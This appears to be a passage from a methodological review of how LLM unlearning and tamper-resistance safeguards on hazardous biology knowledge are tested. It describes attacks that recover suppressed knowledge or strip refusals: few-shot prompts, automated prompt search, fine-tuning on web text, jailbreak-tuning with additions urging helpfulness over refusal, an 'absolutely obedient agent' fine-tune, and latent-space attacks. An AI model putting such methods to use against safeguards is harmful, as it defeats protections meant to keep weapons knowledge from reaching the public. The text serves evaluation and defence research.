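Scores for the other methods hardly changed. The next table covers one set of safeguarded versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by letter probability before any attack. The last column shows scores on tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU that roughly measures general ability.

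| Method | Original questions | Best of ten rewordings | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| PB&J | 32.3 | 35.2 | 61.2 |
| RR | 32.4 | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 30.0 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| GradDiff | 27.4 | 28.8 | 45.6 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 26.8 | 37.2 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the highest of ten scores will usually be above the original even if rewording has no effect. TAR's rise of nearly four points is probably real but small. RepNoise and GradDiff have low tinyMMLU scores, which suggests another reason for their resistance. The training may have damaged the models generally, and a model that has trouble with ordinary questions will not do well on reworded virology questions.

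### What solved examples can do

Five solved questions in a prompt can raise a hazard score in several ways. They show the model that a letter comes after "Answer:", which helps if unlearning has disrupted that pattern. They may restore an ability that unlearning suppressed, by moving the model's activations away from the state in which it produces nonsense. If they come from the same subject as the test, they may also supply knowledge, since a solved virology question states a fact about virology.

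An attacker benefits from all three, but the first shows a fault in the test and the second shows a fault in the unlearning. The third may show neither, because the tester has put the knowledge into the prompt.

Using examples from an unrelated subject rules out the third possibility, that the examples taught the model the answers. Llama with RMU shows the format effect fairly clearly. Five elementary mathematics questions nearly doubled the share of WMDP biology questions it answered, from 36% to 70%, but the accuracy of its answers stayed at about 30%. In the experiment on the whole of biology, Doshi and Stickland scored the models on ten biology and medicine subjects from MMLU, so its results are not hazard scores. Five solved questions about jurisprudence raised the share that Llama with RMU answered from roughly 40% to 89%, and the accuracy of its answers also rose, from 34% to 42%.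 The jurisprudence questions could not have taught the model biology, so it must still have had some biological knowledge.

Even this does not fully separate format from suppressed ability, because the model might have ranked the correct letter first all along while writing something else. Scoring the zero-shot and few-shot prompts by letter probability would distinguish the two. If only the score on written answers rises with the examples, they have repaired the format. If the letter-probability score rises too, they have brought out knowledge that the zero-shot prompt did not reach.

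The undefended model should get the same examples. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) did this in *RepSelect*, using WMDP biology questions that did not overlap with the test questions. Their undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.5% without examples and 51.7% with five. A version unlearned with NPO, which trains a model to give hazardous answers a lower probability than the original model did, went from 13.9% to 51.1%. The examples raised the undefended model's score by about 2 points and the unlearned model's by about 37, so they can't simply be making the test easier. They almost entirely reversed the effect of NPO, although 13.9% is below chance for four options, so part of the gain may again come from help with the answer format.

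This control does not settle whether the examples gave the unlearned model new information, because the undefended model may already have learned everything in them. A better check would use a model that never learned the subject, such as one whose developers filtered it out of the training data. If five examples raise that model's score, they are supplying knowledge or clues. Shuffling the answer letters in the examples would be another useful control, since it keeps the format and subject but removes the correct answers.

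Sondej and colleagues report that their own method, RepSelect, kept the score at 0.1% after five examples, and call it nearly immune to few-shot prompting. If their prompts listed four options, a score that far below chance would mean the model almost never gave a readable answer. An undefended Qwen3.5-9B, a capable recent model, scored only 16.3% on the same measure, so the measure evidently misses some of what a model knows. Sondej and colleagues also tuned each unlearning method to give the lowest possible answer probability after a five-example prompt, which may favor settings that break the answer format as well as settings that remove knowledge.

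Few-shot prompting can fail to recover knowledge from an unlearned model even when another prompt succeeds. Jang and colleagues gave their RMU and ELM models five solved WMDP biology questions, none of which overlapped with the test, and found no useful recovery from either model. Yet Hindi filler text in the prompt had largely undone ELM's unlearning. A failure to recover knowledge with few-shot examples is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

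### Automated prompt search

Testers can also let a program look for prompts. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, did this for 100 biology questions from WMDP on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none of them attacked. The ordinary prompt gave scores between 21% and 32%. After the search, the scores ranged from 31% to 93%:

| Unlearning method | Ordinary prompt | After prompt search |
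|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL | 32 | 93 |
| UNDIAL | 26 | 85 |
| IDKDPO | 28 | 69 |
| NPO | 25 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 22 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 21 | 31 |

The two columns measure different things, because the second counts a question as recovered if the correct letter came first under any one of up to 4,220 prompts. A model that answered each rewording with a random letter would give the correct one at least once on 94% of the questions after ten rewordings. Real models are more consistent than that, but chance clearly contributes to the scores in the second column.

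The search also used the correct answer to decide which prompts to keep and improve, so an attacker who lacks the answer could not run it. A prompt written by a program with access to the answer may contain hints, and in some of the published examples the rewritten question has a slightly different meaning. The 93% is best taken as a sign that the model's answers are easy to change, not as an accuracy that anyone could obtain in use.

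Low scores after the search are also ambiguous. In both of the published WMDP examples for SimNPO, the model gave option B a probability above 80% on the original question. A model that nearly always answers B will score near 25% under almost any prompt, whether or not unlearning removed the knowledge being tested.

Rybak and colleagues report no search on the undefended model, which would have shown how high the score can go. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, ran that control in a similar search, using harmless questions about invented authors whose biographies they had trained into the model. The search recovered answers in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases from four unlearned models and in 87.5% from the model before unlearning. Simply translating the questions recovered 2.95%. The search's similar results before and after unlearning suggest that unlearning gave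 little protection against it. The exact percentages are less dependable, because another language model judged whether each reply leaked the answer, and a human check agreed with it on seven of ten replies. The search would also need to be run on a model that had never seen the biographies, to show how often a lucky guess is counted as a recovery.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

An attacker with an open-weight model can fine-tune it as well as prompt it. Doshi and Stickland also fine-tuned their unlearned models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages not specifically related to weapons. The table below shows scores, in percent, on the WMDP biology questions. Only the third column was measured after an attack.

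| Model | Best prompt, no fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on web text | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr LLMU | 25.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| Zephyr RMU | 29.3 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| Llama LLMU | 37.4 | 72.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama RMU | 21.3 | 72.0 | 71.0 |

Every model returned to roughly its undefended score. A model is unlikely to have learned that much specialized biology from 1,000 steps of training on ordinary web pages, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Cybersecurity scores recovered just as fully. In the experiment on all of biology, 100 steps were usually enough for scores to recover.

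This affects how to read Jang and colleagues' claim that RMU shows robust knowledge removal. They tested the published RMU version of Zephyr, which Doshi and Stickland also fine-tuned. No rewording raised its letter-probability score much above 34%, and probing found nothing, yet fine-tuning on web text raised its score to 65.7%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), by other researchers, reports the same pattern, with the RMU version of Zephyr regaining about 28 points after a fine-tuning attack. At least for RMU, a model's resistance to prompts is a poor guide to its resistance to tampering.

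How well a model resists tampering may be an equally poor predictor of how well it resists prompts. When Rybak and colleagues fine-tuned their NPO and SimNPO models on a small amount of the removed material, the two regained accuracy in much the same way, although NPO had reached 60% under the prompt search and SimNPO 33%.

Few-shot scores measured after a fine-tuning attack are scarce. Sondej and colleagues come closest, testing the same unlearning methods with few-shot prompts and with fine-tuning, but separately. An attacker with open weights could use both together. Solved examples could have added little to the web-text results above, where the zero-shot score was already back to normal. They might add more after an attack that seems to have failed or only partly succeeded, because fine-tuning may have restored the knowledge but left the model poor at answering with a letter. Giving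 the attacked and undefended models the same five examples from an unrelated subject would test for this without teaching them anything about the hazard.

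## Testing with the attack's own prompt format and with another

A fine-tuned model may learn a new behaviour mainly for prompts formatted like its training examples. A tester who uses a different format may then see little change in its behaviour, while the person who fine-tuned it sees a large change. Most of the evidence comes from refusal tests on fine-tuned chat models.

### How a behaviour becomes attached to a format

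Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the training replies become more probable after the training prompts. Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model on a thousand cooking questions, each with the heading "Recipe desk" above it and a reply in French below it. The model could learn to answer everything in French, or to answer in French only when it sees the heading. Both would fit the training data equally well, because every example has the heading. The model probably learns a mixture of the two, and a tester who leaves out the heading will see only the tendency to answer in French that doesn't depend on it.

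Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and part of that drop may depend on the template around the training examples. This can happen even when the examples are harmless, because they still train the model to follow whatever instructions the prompt contains.

### The same model in several templates

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, ran an early controlled study of this. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, using one template at a time, and then tested each resulting model in all the templates. Three of the templates used the model's chat markers:

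- The plain template put the question between the markers.
- The Alpaca template, named after a well-known instruction dataset, added a sentence about completing a task and headings for the instruction and the response.
- The safety template added Meta's recommended instructions to be helpful and avoid harmful content.

The test set, DirectHarm4, has 400 direct requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. Lyu and colleagues chose these categories because fine-tuned models seemed especially likely to comply with them. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the percentage of replies that scored 5, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. Bold marks the matched pairs, in which training and test used the same template.

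| Template used in fine-tuning | Tested in plain | Tested in Alpaca | Tested in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.8 | 4.8 | under 1 |
| Plain | **11.0** | 20.5 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca | 8.1 | **46.4** | 1.0 |
| Safety | 6.8 | 18.9 | **18.1** |

After mathematics training in the Alpaca template, the model complied with 46.4% of the requests in that template and 8.1% in the plain one. The training had raised compliance by nearly 42 points in the Alpaca template but only about 5 in the plain one, so a tester who used only the plain template would have missed most of the increase.

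The results in the last column led Lyu and colleagues to recommend fine-tuning without safety instructions and adding them afterwards. Training with the plain template and testing with the safety one produced 1.1% harmful replies, compared with 18.1% when the safety template was used for both. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell only from 33.5% to 30.0%. The method could help a company that hosts a model and controls its template, which is the use they had in mind. It does little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can delete the instructions.

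The 1.1% is also poor evidence about the effect of mismatch between the training and test templates. The safety template includes an instruction not to produce harmful content, which would lower the rate somewhat whatever template the training had used.

### Separating mismatch from the templates themselves

The plain and Alpaca templates can be compared more cleanly because neither contains safety instructions. One may still bring out more harmful replies than the other, or do more damage in training. Averaging the two matched pairs, and separately the two mismatched pairs, largely cancels these differences, because each average includes each template once in training and once in testing. Lyu and colleagues report the results needed to calculate these averages for five combinations of model and training data. OpenOrca is a large collection of general instructions, and ChatDoctor contains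 patient-doctor conversations. The figures are DirectHarm4 percentages after fine-tuning.

| Model and training data | Average of matched pairs | Average of mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 28.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, OpenOrca | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ChatDoctor | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 23.5 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8 | 78.1 |

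In the first two rows, matching the training and test templates raises the rate by about 14 and 17 points. The OpenOrca average includes the widest gap, from a model trained in the Alpaca template that scored 44.8% in that template and 5.0% in the plain one. These figures come from a single run, but a 40-point gap on 400 requests is far too large to be sampling error.

The other rows show little or no effect. ChatDoctor training had not raised compliance with these requests even in the matched templates, so a mismatched template could not hide an increase. Before fine-tuning, Mistral already gave harmful replies to 43% of the requests in the Alpaca template and 50% in the plain one, and afterwards it complied with most of them in both. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, shows a gap of 5 points, which could be chance because each template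 had only one run.

A mismatched test therefore seems most misleading when a model refused reliably before fine-tuning and the fine-tuning weakened that refusal without removing it. Many safeguarded models may well be in this state after a partly successful attack. But the models tested were small or old, the fine-tuning data were harmless, and none of the models had a safeguard designed to resist tampering. Lyu and colleagues also say they don't understand why a model keeps refusing in one template after it has stopped in another.

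### Format beyond the template

The style of the question can also affect the hazard score. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests, called GSM-Danger, that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour. With the plain template in both training and testing, fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the rate of harmful replies from 4% to 22% on these requests and from 2.8% to 11.0% on the direct requests of DirectHarm4.

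They then mixed 2,483 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response, into the mathematics data. Compliance fell to 0.3% on the direct requests but only to 14% on the mathematics-style requests. The added requests were mostly single sentences asking for help with something harmful, much like those in DirectHarm4. Adding them apparently reduced compliance less on requests that resembled the rest of the fine-tuning data, so a test of only direct requests would have missed much of the remaining compliance.

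How well a model shows a skill can also depend on the prompt format, which matters for tests of hazardous knowledge. Lyu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics using the Alpaca wording without any chat markers. The model solved 34.0% of the test problems in that template. In a shorter template, also without chat markers, it solved only 6.1%, down from 15.3% before fine-tuning. Some of this drop may come from parse failures, but a tester who used only the shorter template would have concluded that the training had made the model worse at mathematics.

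An attack that restores biology knowledge through questions and answers in a chat template could have the same problem when tested with the standard WMDP prompt, which has no chat template. The problem probably affected the attacks on the second TAR checkpoint less, because they trained the model on passages of biology text. No one appears to have measured how much such a mismatch changes WMDP scores.

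### Harmless fine-tuning on RepNoise

RepNoise is a safeguard meant to stop later fine-tuning from making a model comply with harmful requests. It trains the model until its internal activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that before an attack it did not change the safety of a chat model in ordinary use. After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the model reportedly still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions.

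Qi and colleagues tested the published RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it separately on two sets of 100 harmless examples. The first set gave the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent and paired ordinary requests with replies that began by agreeing. The second contained ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, selected by a method for finding harmless examples that weaken refusal. They trained for 25 passes through each set and repeated each experiment five times.

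They then asked harmful questions from three test sets, putting each question in the template that matched the fine-tuning data. They reported the scores only in a plot and concluded that the model had largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. As with TAR and RMU, the safeguard had probably left the harmful material in the model.

Qi and colleagues report no mismatched control. Their conclusion about RepNoise doesn't need one, because the model must still contain the information if it can produce it in any format. But a mismatched control would help show how easily somebody could break the safeguard by accident. Lyu and colleagues used the same underlying chat model, and in their tests changing the template lowered the rate from 46% to 8%. If RepNoise models behave similarly, people who used the fine-tuned model with another template might notice little change.

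The original RepNoise tests shared questions, as well as a prompt format, with the attack data. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the safeguard and attack the model. This overlap could have helped both the safeguard and the attack, so it is hard to say which way it biased the result. The team then repeated the attack with new attack and test sets that shared no questions with each other or with the safeguard's training data. The RepNoise model and the undefended one showed no significant difference, so in this case the overlap does not explain why the safeguard failed.

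### Attacks that add a fixed pattern to the prompt

An attacker can also deliberately tie a behaviour to a prompt format. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful requests with a fixed addition to each prompt, then tested them with the same addition. Some additions were random words or unrelated text. Others asked for a particular style or for a reply in code or another language, and one group urged the model to put helpfulness above refusal.

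The main experiments used 100 harmful examples, usually mixed with 4,900 harmless ones to get past the checks on commercial fine-tuning services. Most of the models were closed, but the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were also tested. StrongREJECT scored replies to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, combining willingness to answer with how specific and convincing the answer was.

GPT-4o scored around 0.35 when neither the training data nor the test prompts had added text, and 0.7 or more when both included a style instruction. Additions that pressed the model to be helpful produced the highest scores, close to the maximum on nearly every model. Murphy and colleagues got only part of the effect when they trained on plain harmful requests and used the addition only in the test.

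They did not report a score for the opposite case, in which the training data contain the addition and the test leaves it out, so the results cannot show how far the new behaviour depends on the addition. If that score stayed high, the addition would have helped the model lose its refusals in general. If it dropped to the original model's level, anyone who didn't know about the addition would see almost none of the harmful behaviour.

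The results for open-weight models were less consistent. At intermediate settings, the additions that pressed for helpfulness clearly beat plain harmful data on both Llama and Qwen, but an addition that only stated the year, used as a trigger with little meaning, did not reliably do so. For Qwen, Murphy and colleagues also put the command that turns off its written reasoning in every training and test prompt. This kept the formats matched and made Qwen comparable with the other models, but it does not show how the attacked model would behave with reasoning turned on.

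A fixed pattern can also make scoring harder. Murphy and colleagues used MMLU questions to check whether the OpenAI models had kept their general knowledge. Because the different attacks changed how the models presented their answers, the researchers had GPT-4.1 pick out the answer letter from each reply.

### Whether the matched format is the fair one

One reason to test in the attack's own format is that the attacker chose that format and can easily use it again. A test in a different format measures how the model responds to prompts that the attacker has no reason to use. A developer who reported only the 5.0% from the OpenOrca experiment would greatly underestimate the risk, because the person who fine-tuned the model could get 44.8%.

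I would accept this as an argument for including the matched format, but not for stopping there. -->

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned each of the five combinations of model and data above with each of the three chat templates, which gave fifteen models. In nine of the fifteen, a mismatched template produced more harmful replies than the matched one. Three of those nine gaps are too small to mean much, but others are large. After training on OpenOrca with the safety template, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 21.5% of the requests in that template and 45.8% in the Alpaca template. For Mistral, trained on GSM8K with the safety template, the figures were 48% and 80%.

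The obvious explanation for these cases is that the matched test kept the safety instructions in the prompt, which an attacker would remove. Leaving out the chat markers can have a similar effect. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, the Llama model trained on GSM8K in the safety template gave harmful replies to 0.3% in the matched format. In the Alpaca wording without chat markers, the rate rose from 0.2% before fine-tuning to 10.1% after, and the matched test would have missed almost all of that change.

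The score measured in the attack's own prompt format is a lower bound on the worst case. Testers should also use at least the model's ordinary chat template and a format without chat markers, and should drop any safety instructions. Running the same formats on the model before fine-tuning shows how much of each score the attack caused. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies to 27.3% of the DirectHarm4 requests in the plain template before any fine-tuning, and to 22.8% after training in that template, so the second figure is not evidence that the training damaged the model's safety.

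Testing with a different format from the attack's can still be useful. People who download a modified model will often run it in whatever chat template their software supplies, without knowing how its maker trained it. The score in that template is a reasonable guide to how the model will behave for them. It can also show whether fine-tuning changed the model broadly or only in one format.

But ordinary users' prompts may also reach the model in the format used for fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues note that developers commonly keep the same template after fine-tuning, because changing it can hurt performance on the intended task. Users of a mathematics tutor built this way would be exposed to any loss of refusal that comes with that format. To estimate their risk, a tester has to find out which template the finished product uses.

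## Letter choices and full answers: the filtered-data models

WMDP's standard prompt lists four possible answers, so a model can gain marks by comparing them as well as by knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also scored the biology questions without showing the options. Before any attack, the safeguarded models kept about half of the undefended model's above-chance score when the options were listed, but little or none of it when they were not.

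### Filtered models and their attackers

The safeguard keeps hazardous text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific papers and more instructions with replies. They trained the models only long enough for the unfiltered one to pass 50% on WMDP biology, so the models are weak for their size. None had chat training.

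Both filters used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers. The strong filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% of those in the final mix. The weak filter treated the main data the same way, but in the final mix a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and discarded only 5.0% of the mix.

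For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a small set of added weights until the model's activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. Another version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke hazardous output while training the model not to produce it. They left out TAR, which they considered compute-intensive and delicate.

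The main attack fine-tuned each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, which is two passes through the same WMDP papers. There were four runs, two updating all the weights and two using LoRA. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. WMDP's questions come from these papers, so the attack teaches material very close to the test. For a filtered model, a higher score afterwards mostly reflects new learning, whereas an unlearned model may be regaining knowledge it already had.

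Filtering doesn't always work this well. Casper and colleagues mention a filter that was ineffective for gpt-oss and note that developers often publish too little detail for a precise comparison.

### Removing questions that models can guess

Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. To find questions with this kind of shortcut, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. The researchers then removed the 405 questions that all three models got right. The remaining 868 form the Robust version, which still lists the options in the prompt.

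Removing these questions seems to have worked fairly well. On the questions that remain, the three models' options-only accuracy works out at about 34%, 29% and 27%, against 25% for guessing. These figures make the removal look slightly more effective than it was, because the same three models were used to choose which questions to drop, and another model might use other patterns in the options.

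Some of the removed questions probably tested knowledge too. A model that knows virology may recognize that only one of four statements is true without seeing the question. The strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on the removed questions and by only 9 on those that stayed. If the removed questions had depended only on clues such as answer length, filtering out biology papers would presumably have lowered accuracy on them much less.

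### Scoring the full answer

The other version, called Verified Cloze, uses full-answer-probability scoring and doesn't list the options. Its prompt contains an instruction to complete biology questions with the correct answer, then the question after "Question:" and one of the four answer texts after "Answer:". The harness runs this once for each answer and picks the one with the highest length-normalized log-probability.

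Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 such questions and removed them, leaving 1,076. The main test was presumably zero-shot, since the cloze prompt they print has no solved examples and they ran a 16-example version as a separate attack.

Suppose the question is why bakers cut the top of a loaf before baking. The numbers below are invented. The letter probabilities come from a prompt that lists the options, and the other columns come from a prompt that does not.

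| Answer | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the full text | Tokens | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. To control where the crust splits | 0.42 | −13.0 | 6 | −2.17 |
| B. To add flavor | 0.15 | −4.5 | 3 | −1.50 |
| C. To save time | 0.08 | −5.0 | 3 | −1.67 |
| D. To cool it down | 0.10 | −7.8 | 4 | −1.95 |

Letter-probability scoring picks A, which is correct, and full-answer scoring picks B. To score B, the harness takes the probability of each token given everything before it, say 0.50 for "To", 0.10 for "add" and 0.22 for "flavor". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −2.30 and −1.51, which add up to −4.5. Dividing by the number of tokens, three, gives a score of −1.50.

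B gets the highest score because it is a stock phrase in writing about food. The correct answer has an unexpected word near its start. If "control" has a probability of only 0.01 after "To", that token alone lowers the answer's log-probability by 4.6. When the options are in the prompt, the model only has to identify A as the best fit for the question, even if it gives A's wording a low probability.

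Dividing by length reduces the penalty on long answers but leaves the advantage of common phrases. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would move A from last place to second. A tester could partly correct for common phrases by scoring each answer again after a prompt with no question and subtracting that score.

### Before the attack

The table shows percentage accuracy on each set of questions before any attack. I calculated recovery from the unrounded scores, taking 25% as chance. The paper's separate tables give Robust scores for the same models that differ from these by less than a percentage point.

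| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Recovery, strong | Recovery, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273, options listed | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 54% | 58% |
| 405 removed as guessable | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 | 50% | 66% |
| 868 Robust | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 53% | 49% |
| 1,076 Cloze, no options | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | −5% | 16% |

Removing the guessable questions lowered every raw score but hardly changed recovery for the strong filter, because the undefended model lost points too. Removing the answer options cut the strong filter's recovery from 53% to −5%. The undefended model scores only 11 points above chance on this cloze version, so a standard error of 1.3 points in a filtered model's score becomes a standard error of about 12 points in recovery. The strong filter's drop is still much too large to be sampling error. The weak filter's drop is probably real, but this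 is less certain.

O'Brien and colleagues regard the cloze result as the better sign of what the filtered models know, and some evidence supports this. The filtered models score 34% or 35% on the Robust questions, about what Llama 3.3 scored without seeing the question. Much of the filtered models' remaining letter score may therefore come from the wording of the options. Testing them on the options alone would help to settle this.

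But cloze scoring also misses knowledge in models that nobody has safeguarded. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6% on the Robust questions and 46.3% on the cloze ones. Gemma-3 4B outscored the unfiltered model by 9 points on the Robust version but scored almost exactly the same on the cloze version. The question sets overlap but aren't identical, which may explain some of these differences. Still, a model's knowledge of biology could be enough to pick the correct statement from four, but not enough to give that statement a high probability when the options aren't shown. Such a model would score near chance on the cloze test, though an attacker who could supply the candidate answers might still get some use out of it.

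The ranking of safeguards changes with the version of the questions too. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the Robust questions but slightly worse on the cloze ones. The strong and weak filters also change order, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice tests along with the biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after running the blocklist over them. The unfiltered model's Robust score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. Both models improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained nearly 10 points.

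Adding sixteen solved WMDP questions to the prompt was a harder test. Filtering held up better than no safeguard but worse than circuit breaking, and it was especially robust in the cloze version, which doesn't list the answer options. The filtered models had little hazardous knowledge to recover, so any gain they made with listed options probably came from clues in the examples or from getting better at choosing between options.

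### After tampering

O'Brien and colleagues give the scores after fine-tuning only as curves, but the models rank in the same order in both versions. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog summary, reports that every model improved on WMDP and that the filtered ones stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. The model protected by circuit breaking alone returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training. Circuit breaking also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not raise the filtered models' scores.

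EleutherAI counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the baseline after the attack. This standard is fairly low, because a model could close most of the gap and still pass. For a worst-case estimate, the size of the remaining gap on each version matters more than whether a gap remains.

Other forms of tampering did give different results on the two versions. In a latent-space attack, the attacker adds a disturbance to the model's activations as it processes the prompt, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues optimized the disturbance on 32 held-out questions to make the model answer correctly. The attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models when the options were listed, but failed on the cloze version. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training was the better defense against it on the Robust questions, while filtering was better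 on the cloze ones.

They suggest that the attack taught the filtered models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. This seems plausible, since 32 questions can't teach much virology. But the Robust version was supposed to rule out such tricks, so either some remained or the attack also drew on biology knowledge that the filter had let through.

Results for a failed safeguard also depended on the question format. O'Brien and colleagues added rewritten biology papers full of false statements to the training data of filtered models, hoping to make the models harder to attack. When the test listed answer options, fine-tuning attacks progressed slightly more slowly than against filtering alone. The other tests showed no improvement, and the rewritten papers sometimes made things worse, so a tester who used only letter choices might have reported a small success.

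How strong an attack appears can also depend on the version of the test. In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 150 million tokens of documents that the filter had removed and, separately, on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. The WMDP papers raised scores more on both versions of the test, by an especially large margin on the cloze version. Papers that contain the facts behind the questions may also contain wording close to the answers, which would help most when the score depends on the probability of that wording. O'Brien and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the removed documents contained less of the relevant information.

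A tampered model's score also depends on what the tester puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract. After a fine-tuning attack, however, none of the safeguards stopped the models from using the abstract, and testing the attacked model without it would not have revealed that failure.

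### Letters compared with written replies

Neither version of the test requires the model to write anything. Qi and colleagues read the full replies of the first TAR checkpoint and found correct answers that scoring by letter probabilities had missed. Jang and colleagues, however, found that scores for written answers closely matched letter scores. Both results come from safeguarded models before any attack.

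The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams meant different things by a written answer. Jang and colleagues meant a single letter. If a model's most probable token is a letter, it is also the most probable of the four letters, so the two scores agree on every question the model answers. They can differ only on parse failures, so the close match can't show what the models would have written in a full sentence.

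Qi and colleagues scored whole replies, written under a chat template, so they could count an answer that appeared several words into the reply. They also examined a single checkpoint, while Jang and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods. Scores can agree well across a group like that even if one model is an exception.

Refusals are another reason to score letters rather than written text. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) took the most probable of the four letters as the answer, to detect knowledge that a model might still have when it refuses to reply. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary refusal training on Zephyr-7B, and a test that marked refusals as wrong would have made all three look alike.

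Before any attack, the three models still had similar scores on WMDP biology when measured by letter probability. RMU scored 29.9%, NPO 29.5% and the refusal-trained model 27.9%, compared with 64.4% for the unprotected model. The refusal training may explain why letter scores did not reveal the third model's knowledge. For each hazardous question, it rewarded a refusal and penalized the full text of the correct option, so it could have made the correct answer less likely as well as teaching the model to decline.

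The models still contained the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues also read the letter probabilities from the models' intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. With no change to the weights, the refusal-trained model's score rose to at least 48% at its best layer, while RMU's reached only 31.8%. They then fine-tuned the models on ten texts from the retain set, which has no overlap with the hazardous material. The refusal-trained model's ordinary letter score rose to 57.0% and RMU's to 61.6%.

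## Greedy decoding and repeated sampling

A tester who scores written answers has to choose how the model picks each token and how many replies to collect. Letter-probability scoring avoids both choices, because temperature never changes which letter ranks first. For written answers, testers often collect one greedy reply per question, which can miss an answer that the model would give in one reply out of five. Collecting many replies makes such an answer more likely to appear, but it also gives a model that knows nothing more chances to guess correctly. Apart from a retest of RepNoise, the evidence comes from models that nobody had attacked after their safeguard training.

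### How temperature and top-p change the next token

A model computes a raw score for every possible next token, divides the scores by the temperature T, and converts the results into probabilities. Dividing by T has the same effect as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature below one favors the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above one evens out the differences. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches p, discards the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

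Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The gas that makes dough rise is". The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | T = 1 | T = 0.2 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.6 | T = 1, top-p 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nitrogen | 0.50 | 0.926 | 0.38 | 0.625 | 1 |
| carbon | 0.30 | 0.072 | 0.29 | 0.375 | 0 |
| oxygen | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| steam | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

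Greedy decoding picks the wrong token, "nitrogen", every time, so the model appears not to know the answer, although it would start the correct answer in 30% of samples at a temperature of one. An unlearning method can therefore pass a greedy test by moving the correct token from most likely to second most likely.

The last column shows why a tester should report both temperature and top-p. With top-p at 0.2, the model keeps only its most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2, which is equivalent to greedy decoding even at a temperature of one. At a temperature of 0.2 with no top-p limit, "carbon" still has a 7% chance, so 128 samples would almost certainly include it.

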